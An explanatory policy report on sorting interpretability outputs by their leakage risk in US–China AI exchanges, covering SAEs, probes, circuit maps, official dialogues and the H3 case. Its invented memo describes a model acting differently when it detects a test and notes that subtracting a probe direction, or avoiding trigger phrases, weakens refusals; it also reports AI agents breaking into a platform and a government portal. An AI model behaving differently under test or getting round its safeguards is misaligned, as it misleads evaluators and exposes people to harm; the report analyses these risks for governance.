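# Which interpretability findings can be shared with rival states: sorting them by leakage risk

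## What are interpretability outputs, and why would rivals share them?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between the prompt and the answer. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose constants, called parameters, are set by an automated training process. Developers design that process but do not write the parameters themselves, so they cannot look up how the model does a sum or why it refuses a request. Interpretability researchers try to work this out. The methods they find can be odd. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that did modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2) using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into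 waves. Researchers recognised the strategy only in retrospect.

Interpretability outputs are the methods, datasets, trained tools, measurements and findings that such work produces and that one party could share with another. The question is which of them a government or laboratory in the United States could share with a counterpart in China, or the other way round, without giving away a competitive advantage or weakening the safeguards on its own models. There is reason to worry about this, because the goals Sharkey and colleagues list for the field include both monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and improving how models train and run.

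### From activations to features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one and from the lists of earlier tokens. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Unlike the model's parameters, its activations change with every prompt.

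Anyone who has a model's parameters can run it and record its activations, while someone using it through a chat window sees only its answers. This is why it matters whether a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Most frontier models (the most capable of their time) are not open-weight, because their developers keep the parameters secret.

Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret. Researchers who tried to work out what each number stands for found that a single neuron, one unit of the network, tends to respond to several unrelated things, a property they call polysemanticity. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and they judge whole layers too coarse to be the right unit. Much of the field now looks for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern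 across the whole list of activations, such as "up a little in the first place, down a lot in the fifth", and a feature is a direction that tends to be active when a particular concept is present.

One widely used tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, give its usual form. Let $h$ be the list of $D$ numbers at one layer. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of $K$ numbers, one per feature:

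$$z = f(W_e h + b_e)$$

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list from $z$:

$$\hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of numbers with $K$ rows and $D$ columns, and each row works as a detector for one feature. $W_d$ has $D$ rows and $K$ columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. The terms $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets, and $f$ and $g$ are simple functions that act on each number separately; a common choice for $f$ sets every negative number to zero. During training the language model itself stays frozen. Only the SAE changes, under two pressures: the rebuilt list $\hat{h}$ should come close to $h$, and few entries of $z$ should differ from zero. A common way to combine them is to minimise

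$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the training process penalises active features.

A toy case with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the SAE has four features, with these directions: French text (1, 0), computer code (−1, 0), sport (0, 1) and contract law (0, −1). Let the rows of the encoder be the same four directions, let every entry of $b_e$ be −0.1, and let the decoder add nothing of its own. Now the model reads a clause from a French lease, and the activations at this layer are $h = (3, -2)$. The encoder computes

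$$W_e h + b_e = (2.9,\ -3.1,\ -2.1,\ 1.9)$$

and, with the negative values set to zero, $z = (2.9, 0, 0, 1.9)$. Two numbers that meant nothing to a reader have become "French, strongly; contract law, somewhat less; nothing else". The decoder then adds 2.9 times (1, 0) to 1.9 times (0, −1) and gets $\hat{h} = (2.9, -1.9)$. That is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.02, though not identical to it. The toy does cheat in one respect. French and computer code point in exactly opposite directions, so they could never be active together. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves room for a great many directions that overlap only slightly.

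Marcílio-Jr and Eler used an SAE that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had trained on SmolLM2, a small open-weight model. It has 36,864 features at the layer they studied. The SAE's name indicates a 64-fold expansion, so the layer's own list would have 576 numbers and the decoder table about 21 million entries, all fitted to that one layer of SmolLM2.

A feature comes out of training as a direction with no name, so someone has to label it. Marcílio-Jr and Eler ran 1.7 million sentences through the model, kept the 16 passages that activated each feature most strongly, and had another language model, GPT5-mini, write a short description from those. According to its description, feature 3522 responds to keyboard keys and shortcuts such as Ctrl and Alt. Other descriptions are less clear, such as that of feature 11714, which covers file extensions and command-line keywords but also "eyes",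 "dry" and "nasal". These labels are guesses from the strongest examples, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler aimed to make them easier to browse, not to test them. Larger SAEs often have hundreds of thousands or millions of features, far more than people can check by hand.

### Dictionaries, probes, steering and circuit maps

A dictionary is the full set of features that an SAE or similar tool has found for one model, with their directions and usually their labels. It describes the model whose activations it was built from, and how far it applies to other models is an empirical question.

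To build a probe, researchers first pick a concept, such as whether a statement is true. They then collect activations from prompts with and without it, and fit a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The simplest probe is a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and its score is $w \cdot h + b$. With the weights (0, −1) and no offset, a probe for contract law in the toy layer would give the French lease a score of 2. Probes are popular largely because they take little compute to train, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that they detect correlations in the activations and need carefully chosen data. If every true statement in the training set happens to be short, the probe may be detecting length instead of truth.

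Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to see how its answer changes. To steer with an SAE, researchers take a feature's direction from the decoder and add or subtract a multiple of it from $h$. Adding three units of the contract law direction to the toy activations turns (3, −2) into (3, −5). If the model then starts writing about leases, that is stronger evidence for the label than example passages are, because the researchers have changed the supposed cause and seen the effect. Steering can also be used to control a model, which requires access to the model's internals.

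A circuit map, or attribution graph, is a diagram of which features influence which others as a model produces an answer. To draw one, researchers run a prompt, record the active features at each layer, and estimate how much each contributed to later features and to the final output. For the question "What is the capital of the country where the Rhône rises?", a map might have an arrow from features for the river to features for Switzerland, and another from there to the answer, Bern. Each map covers only one prompt, and its arrows are estimates based on an approximate reconstruction of the model's computation.

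### Seven kinds of output

No government or laboratory appears to have published a scheme that sorts interpretability outputs by what they would reveal to a rival, so the division below is a working one.

- Methods demonstrated on open-weight models: recipes, usually with code, for training an SAE, fitting a probe or tracing a circuit, which researchers have tried out on a model that anyone can download.
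- Negative results: reports that a technique failed, or that it did no better than something simpler.
- Aggregate findings: statements about models in general or on average, such as how the quality of reconstruction changes with the size of the SAE, with no individual features attached.
- Evaluation protocols: written procedures for testing a model, including white-box evaluations, which look at its internal activity as well as its answers.
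- Safety-feature taxonomies: organised lists of features linked to safety-relevant behaviour, such as deception or dangerous knowledge.
- Frontier-model dictionaries: the full set of features for a model whose parameters its developer keeps secret.
- Circuit maps of frontier models: diagrams of how the features of such a model act on one another.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

What to share has become a practical question because the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They settled its form when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House gave its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*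 (2026). The passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

China's State Council issued nearly the same text a day later, except that it kept the term AI and put the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions. In both, the two sides exchange views, but neither side promises to hand over anything technical. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

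The main reason for rivals to share interpretability outputs is that an accident with one country's AI can do damage in the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger for a notification through a US-China alert channel would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. In July, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If failures cross borders like this, each government has some interest in the other's models being well tested, even if it hopes they are less capable than its own. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times, in *Despite trust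 deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the channel requires both sides to admit they share vulnerabilities, but doesn't require them to trust each other first.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the same argument for technical exchange. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, their commentary for the Brookings Institution, proposes a modest exchange of technical best practices, without negotiation, on matters such as cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to US models. Among interpretability outputs, a method for testing a model looks like a best practice, but the proposal leaves open whether a dictionary of a frontier model amounts to a form of access to it.

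Trump set a narrower limit after the September summit. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, quoted him as saying that the United States led by at least a year and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Triolo expected how long the incident channel lasts to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

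American suspicion over copying had also grown that month. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to take the output of American frontier models. The Straits Times reported that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that the agencies believed this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. The alleged technique is distillation, in which a developer collects another model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, told a congressional committee that the word was a polite scientific term for "steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Distillation needs only a model's ordinary answers. Officials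 who already think rivals can exploit those answers will probably scrutinize any proposal to share a description of the model's internal workings.

Still, Bessent came closest to naming a technical exchange. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention interpretability in the passages reported, but it would come up through testing. White-box evaluations use probes, features or steering to look for problems that a model's answers may not reveal, so officials discussing how to test advanced models could soon have to decide which of these tools to describe, and in how much detail.

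The Shenzhen meeting, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18–19 November, produced less than that. Trump and Xi met on the 19th. In the Chinese readout, the two sides promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for relations as a whole, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, published before the United States had released a readout. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a report by the state agency Xinhua that Rediff carried in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

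Bessent then told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, observed that China's foreign ministry had mentioned human control in general but no specific limits on military systems. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), that Washington seemed to want to manage the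 risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead.

Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices, but neither government appears to have said whether it took place in Shenzhen or what either side would share in such an exchange. The US and China seem to have held no further meeting on AI by late November. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

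## What counts as leakage, and how can its risk be judged?

When a laboratory gives a rival a tool for testing models, it intends the rival to use it for that purpose. Leakage is anything else the rival learns or becomes able to do as a result, and leakage risk is the expected harm from it. Part of that is competitive risk, because the rival may gain capability relative to the side that shared. Other harms have less to do with the competition between them, such as a finding about how a model refuses dangerous requests reaching a criminal who wants to get round the refusals.

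In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two things a rival might learn from track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between private citizens of different countries. Participants might spread know-how for building more dangerous systems, which Guest and Williams call proliferation. They might also reveal how capable their country's systems already are, even without sharing technical detail. If a developer lets slip that it has started testing a model for some dangerous skill, listeners may take this as evidence that the model could plausibly have it. A list of features would carry the same risk, because an entry for planning network intrusions would hint that a model with this skill exists, even though it would not help anyone build one.

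### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give a fuller account of what can go wrong. They name four risks and make no claim that the list is complete:

- Joint safety work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, because techniques that make a system safer can also make it more useful.
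- It may advance the rival's capabilities in particular, through the results or through access to knowledge and resources along the way.
- It may expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. To estimate what an AI-driven cyberattack could do to a country's networks, for instance, researchers may need to know those networks in depth.
- It may give a hostile participant openings for harm, such as planting a backdoor (a hidden flaw to exploit later) in a system that both sides use.

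Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of technical work against these risks.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
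| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification means checking a claim about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The parties can agree beforehand to check only properties they all know about, but inspectors in a data centre might still see more than the check requires. Infrastructure, which includes computing clusters and software packages, has many uses, so a rival could repurpose it, though sharing a system also makes that easier to notice. Evaluations can involve specialist knowledge of weapons or hacking, as well as elicitation techniques that a rival could use to get more out of its own models. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols, but that governments need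 not avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

Interpretability is not one of the four areas, but its outputs would fall into several of them. The paper cites NNsight, a software package for studying the internals of open-weight models, as an example of infrastructure. A written procedure for a white-box evaluation could count as a protocol or as an evaluation, depending on how detailed it is. A dictionary of a frontier model doesn't fit any of the four areas. The sensitive information Bucknall and colleagues have in mind is mostly about technology other than AI, whereas the secrets in a dictionary would be about the model itself. They also based their ratings on argument rather than measurement, so the ratings can be used to choose questions about interpretability but not to answer them.

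### Global and relative gains

Sharing a finding can advance capabilities everywhere or advance a rival's in particular. Suppose the follower in a race needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level. If the two discover something new together and each gains two months of progress from it, the frontier moves forward by two months and the gap stays at twelve. If the leader instead hands over a technique it already uses, the frontier stays where it is, the follower gains two months and the gap shrinks to ten. In general, if sharing adds $a$ months of progress for the leader and $b$ for the follower, the frontier advances by $a$ and the gap shrinks by $b - a$, as long as the follower remains behind.

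Someone who fears powerful AI in anybody's hands should look at $a$. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a large enough $a$ can be a reason not to do the research at all, even without a partner. A leader that mainly fears its rival will look at $b - a$, where the follower has the opposite interest, so the two sides can agree on every technical fact about an output and still disagree about whether to exchange it.

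However, a follower also has reasons to stay silent. While a leader may want to hide how its models work, a follower may want to hide how poorly its own perform. Guest and Williams note that a country which reveals a weakness, such as unreliable AI in its critical infrastructure, shows rivals where to strike. A rival may also act more boldly against a country when it is less uncertain about that country's military AI.

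### When safety technology also helps capability

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, starts from the premise that unsafe AI concerns the United States wherever it comes from. But it warns that safety technology is often dual use, in three ways. First, some techniques can serve different ends without modification. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil Chinese Communist Party ideology just as well as freedom and equality. Second, developers could repurpose other tools. For example, a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks could also help to train it for them. Third, some safety research produces insights that later lead to more capable systems.

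Interpretability is RAND's example of research with that later effect. According to RAND, interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient architectures in a few cases, though people in the field dispute how much they have contributed. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements, while a commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* knew of no real advance that had persisted as models grew. RAND observes that the more efficient systems are no safer, but are easier to build for developers with fewer resources, including Chinese developers under US export controls on hardware. In the terms used above, the leader might gain one month from such a discovery and the follower three, which would both advance the frontier and narrow the gap.

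RAND argues that even a tool that improves only safety could raise the danger, because people with seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. China might put models that had become somewhat safer, but were still unreliable, into military systems where they could spark a crisis. RAND therefore considers non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, safer for talks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out most interpretability outputs. That is a broad conclusion to draw about interpretability from what RAND itself describes as a few cases, all involving insights into architecture. RAND also admits that the seatbelt argument applies to some non-technical help.

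RAND also considers the objection that China's highly skilled researchers will probably discover most of the same things eventually. It accepts that withholding a finding may only delay them, but argues that even a lead of months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

What both sides of this argument are trying to estimate is the marginal gain, meaning the difference between what the rival has after the exchange and what it would have had anyway. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival already has a finding, and $T$ the number of months it would otherwise need to get there. The time that sharing saves the rival, on average, is

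$$(1 - p)\,T$$

If there is an even chance that the rival already has the finding, and it would otherwise need six months to produce it, sharing saves the rival three months on average. RAND's remark about speed implies that each of those months may become more valuable. But the same calculation limits the benefits of sharing. If Chinese researchers would have found a safety technique within weeks, getting it from Americans makes their models safer for only those weeks.

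### What existing schemes sort

The published schemes closest to this problem sort broader categories of information than interpretability outputs. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes three tiers for what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should share with similar institutes in an international network. The tier depends on whether the information might include sensitive proprietary material, and whether leaking it could advance capability research or increase national security risks. The institutes would share low-risk information by default, decide unclear cases individually, and withhold clearly sensitive information from the network for now, though an institute might still give it to a trusted ally.

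This scheme sorts information by detail and timing as well as subject. Thurnherr would share standards for evaluations by default, but puts detailed evaluation methods among the unclear cases. Results from pre-release testing stay in the most restricted tier until the model is released, then move to the middle one. Interpretability is not among the categories. Thurnherr also worries that information given to partners might reach a competitor, which is certain when the competitor is the recipient.

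Guest and Williams sort technical safety research by how much it would help a rival build better systems. They pick out three low-risk fields: keeping AI systems safe when they interact, preventing them from seeking excessive influence, and detecting when they behave abnormally. Interpretability is not among them, but *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a proposal on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists interpretability tools among the methods that mostly serve safety and add minimal capability. The disagreement probably comes partly from treating interpretability as one thing. A recipe for fitting a probe and a new theory of how attention works may both count as interpretability, but they are unlikely to help a rival equally.

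The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* instead looks for common ground in more than 40 policy documents from the two countries. That helps with choosing a subject for a meeting, but not with deciding what a delegate can safely share there.

### Five questions to ask of an output

The five questions below turn the concerns in these sources into tests for a single interpretability output. None of the sources includes all five, and none applies such a list to interpretability.

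1. Is the output already public, or would the rival soon find it alone?
2. Does it describe one developer's model, or models in general?
3. Can the rival use it without access to that model?
4. Does it help capability more than safety?
5. Could it help someone defeat a safeguard?

Sharing an output that is already public usually adds almost no risk. Guest and Williams assume this about dialogues that draw only on published research. But a laboratory that recommends one published method out of twenty also reveals which of them worked on its own models, and that may be more useful to a rival than the method itself.

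Outputs that describe a single model carry more risk than general ones because they can expose a developer's secrets. Guest and Williams warn that a detailed account of how a developer audits its models might reveal facts about the models' architecture or training data, which would make the models easier to replicate. A general statement such as "larger SAEs reconstruct activations better" carries much less of this risk, unless the only evidence for it comes from a secret model.

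A rival may have access to a model's parameters, only to a chat window, or to neither. Without the parameters, a rival can't use a feature's direction to detect or steer anything, but can still learn something from the feature's label. Access can also change after the exchange, if someone steals the parameters or the developer publishes them.

Whether an output helps capability more than safety is the hardest of these things to judge, and interpretability researchers have argued about it for years. In the comments on a 2023 forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one participant argued that publishing was clearly good for the balance between interpretability and capabilities, because so few people worked on the first and so many on the second, and people who aren't trying to improve performance rarely do so by accident. Another replied that interpretability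 had done little for capability only because it didn't yet work well. In this participant's view, researchers' abilities to align a network and to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it, and they would often learn only years later which of the two an insight had helped more.

If the second commenter is right, this question can't distinguish between deep insights, so all of them deserve caution. It may still distinguish a deep insight from a narrow tool, since a probe that detects one kind of false statement gives a developer few ideas for a better architecture. The debate was also about publishing to the whole world, including rival states. A private exchange between governments would matter most for findings that nobody has published.

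Publishing a circuit analysis may weaken safeguards by exposing the mechanism by which a model refuses dangerous queries. An attacker with access to the model could then write queries that do not activate that mechanism, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Editing carries a similar risk. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) notes that a developer who can locate and change features to align a model with human values can also use them to make it more biased or more invasive of privacy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour where the harm warrants it, and developers to use several independent safeguards so that exposing one mechanism does not defeat the others. It does not treat the risk as grounds for restricting the research itself. Neither government gains if such a finding spreads to criminals,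 so a leader and a follower may weigh this risk in much the same way.

The answers do not add up to a score, because an output can pass on four counts and still be bad to share if it shows people how to switch off a model's refusals. A government can release a withheld finding later, but it cannot take back a released one, because the rival has copies and its researchers will remember the idea even if they delete the files. When the answers are unclear, this is a reason to wait, or to share a less detailed version first. But while the government waits, models that the finding could have made safer stay in use.

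### An invented example

Suppose an American laboratory finds that its secret model behaves more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test, which makes its tests unreliable. The laboratory trains a probe to detect when this happens and writes a memo about it. The memo contains a recipe for building such a probe, which the researchers have also tried on an open-weight model. It also gives the weights of the secret model's probe, the layer where the probe works best, and the phrases that most often trigger it. Finally, it notes that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations makes the model refuse fewer dangerous requests. Chinese testers would like the memo because their own models may have the same fault.

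Probes are a familiar technique, so a Chinese team might work out the recipe within a few months. It might also find some of the phrases by trial and error in a chat window, but it could not determine the weights without the model.

The recipe for training a probe applies to models in general, but a trained probe's weights are specific to one model and reveal part of its architecture. A probe needs one weight for every number in the layer's activations, so a list of 12,288 weights discloses the width of that layer. Reporting that the probe works best at layer 70 also discloses that the model has at least 70 layers.

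A rival could use the recipe on its own models at once, but it would need the American model's parameters to run the American probe or subtract its direction. The probe's weights therefore leak information that a rival can't use without those parameters. The phrases reveal little about how the model is built, but anyone with a chat window can use them.

Nothing in the memo would noticeably improve a model's capabilities. By RAND's seatbelt argument, more reliable tests might encourage the other side to deploy its models sooner, but that objection applies to any useful test.

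The risk is to the safeguards. Someone with a dangerous request could leave out the listed phrases to make the prompt look ordinary and the model less cautious. The remark about subtracting the direction would save work for anyone who had stolen the model's parameters and wanted to disable its refusals.

The laboratory could reasonably share the recipe and the open-weight demonstration and withhold everything else. Withholding the rest would sacrifice little, because most of what would help Chinese testers is in the recipe. The answers would be different for a laboratory that had already published its model's parameters. The weights would disclose nothing new about the architecture, since anyone could look up the width of the layer. But anyone who had downloaded the model could act on the remark about refusals within hours.

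## Are methods demonstrated on open models safe to share?

The recipe was the easiest part of the invented memo to share, because the laboratory had also tried it on an open-weight model. Much published interpretability research is also demonstrated on open-weight models. To show that a new kind of SAE works, for example, a team downloads such a model, records its activations, trains the SAE and reports which features it found. A rival can download the same parameters and repeat the whole demonstration. The demonstration doesn't use the team's secret model, so that model's width, features and weak points stay hidden, unless the features of one model can be used to predict those of another, which is a separate question.

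The text used to train an SAE needs more care. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, on text from the same distribution as the models' own training data. Alibaba's Qwen team used in-house training data for its SAEs. There is no obvious way to recover that text from an SAE's weights, but the example passages that researchers use to label features are excerpts from it. A laboratory that shares labelled features should therefore take its examples from public text.

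### What anyone can already download

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, in 2024. Its successor came out on 19 December 2025 and covers Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. It includes SAEs for three places in every layer, each with about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and some at selected layers with a million. The licence allows anyone to reuse and adapt the SAEs if they give credit.

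The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. A transcoder learns to imitate the MLP, the part of each layer in a language model that processes every token separately, using only a few active features, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one place. Transcoders help researchers map circuits because anyone who holds the attention pattern fixed can directly calculate how much one transcoder feature contributes to another. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the output of later layers.

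Tools for drawing the maps are also public. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B*, a page about one of Alibaba's small open-weight models, can generate new circuit maps on the site. Researchers can also run the software themselves, using circuit-tracer, a 2025 library cited in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), or CLT-Forge, cited in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026). The largest model in these releases is Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. Goodfire, an American interpretability company, published SAEs for it in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

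### What Chinese teams have built

Chinese researchers have been making tools like these since at least October 2024. That month, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presented 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. The researchers worked at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutions. They needed no private help from an American laboratory because Meta had made the model available for download.

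Their group, OpenMOSS, has continued this work. Its *Llamascopium* software package spreads the training of SAEs over many machines. In February 2026 the group added a method that replaces both attention and the MLPs with sparse features, so a circuit map can cover both. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge and colleagues, 2026) used the group's tools to follow features through snapshots of a model in training, and found that most begin to form around a specific point and that more complex ones emerge later. Neuronpedia also lists Llama Scope 2, which OpenMOSS released for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026.

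The largest Chinese release among these followed on 30 April (GMT8 Press, 2026). In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes SAEs for every layer of seven of its models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The team counts 14 groups of SAEs, and adding up the layers gives 544 separate SAEs. Alibaba develops its own advanced models and already knows how to inspect them.

The probability $p$ that a Chinese laboratory already has a public method is close to 1, so sharing the method would save it close to zero time, $(1-p)T$. Sharing a new method could save some time. But given this record, a good Chinese team could probably reproduce most new SAE or circuit-tracing methods within months, and it would get them anyway once they were published.

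### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

General methods apply to every model, so they might help a rival build better ones. This is the main objection to sharing them, and the points above don't answer it. People who worry about this usually cite the H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos) architecture.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads in transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Transformers use attention to compare each token with earlier ones. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues argued that this ability accounts for most of what transformers learn from their prompts.

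At Stanford and the University at Buffalo, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this finding to work out why a rival architecture was worse at language. A state space model reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At token $i$, it combines the old memory $x_{i-1}$ with the new input $u_i$, and computes an output $y_i$:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

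The tables $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are learned in training. State space models are attractive because their computation grows more slowly with text length than attention's does. Doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the computation for attention but only slightly more than doubles it for a state space model.

Fu and colleagues gave small models two tests. In the induction head test, a model sees a special marker in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, an existing task, the model must remember several pairs. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the answer is 2. Attention scored 100% on both tests. An older state space model called S4D scored 35.6% on the induction head test and 86.0% on associative recall, and another, Gated State Spaces, scored 6.8% and 78.0%. Fu and colleagues concluded that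 these state space models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare tokens across the sequence.

They then designed a layer to supply both:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three versions of the input, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The inner memory shifts its contents by one place at each token, turning [a, b, c] into [0, a, b], so it keeps a record of the previous token. The outer memory can store information for the rest of the sequence. In the example, when the 2 arrives, the inner memory shows that the previous token was "a", and the first multiplication lets the 2 through to the outer memory. When "a" returns at the end, the second multiplication releases the 2.

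H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tests. Fu and colleagues also trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
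| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Transformer | 20.6 | not applicable |

Most of the hybrid's success seems to come from combining the two architectures rather than from the layer that the induction head research inspired. The finding looks valuable in the first column, where H3 was 3 points better than Gated State Spaces and came within 0.4 of the transformer. But with two attention layers, as in the second column, both designs beat the transformer, and H3 was only 0.2 better than Gated State Spaces.

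Fu and colleagues went on to train hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. These generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers, mainly because state space layers use only their current memory to produce the next token. The team also wrote faster software for training these layers, but neither the software nor the faster generation had much to do with interpretability.

The Hyena architecture built on H3, and Hyena's developers also thanked researchers who had studied how transformers work. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, published the Mamba architecture with Albert Gu a year after H3. Copying remained a weakness, however. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites a paper from the same year titled "Repeat after me: Transformers are better than state space models at copying". A memory of fixed size would explain this, because a long enough text will not fit in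 it.

The spillover was real but modest, and it came from a finding about why transformers are good at language. The induction head research gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think that two simple tests would predict performance on real text. A recipe for training SAEs offers much less such guidance. If H3 is a reason for caution, that caution applies mostly to explanations of why an architecture works.

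### The argument over publishing

The 2023 forum post on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research, which appeared a few months after H3, argued that interpreting actual networks had caused very few gains in capability so far, because most progress had come from high-level ideas and trial and error. But it predicted that the risk would grow as the tools improved. It also argued that a small number of publications would have most of the impact, so publishing five minor results without harm doesn't show that a major one will be harmless. It recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

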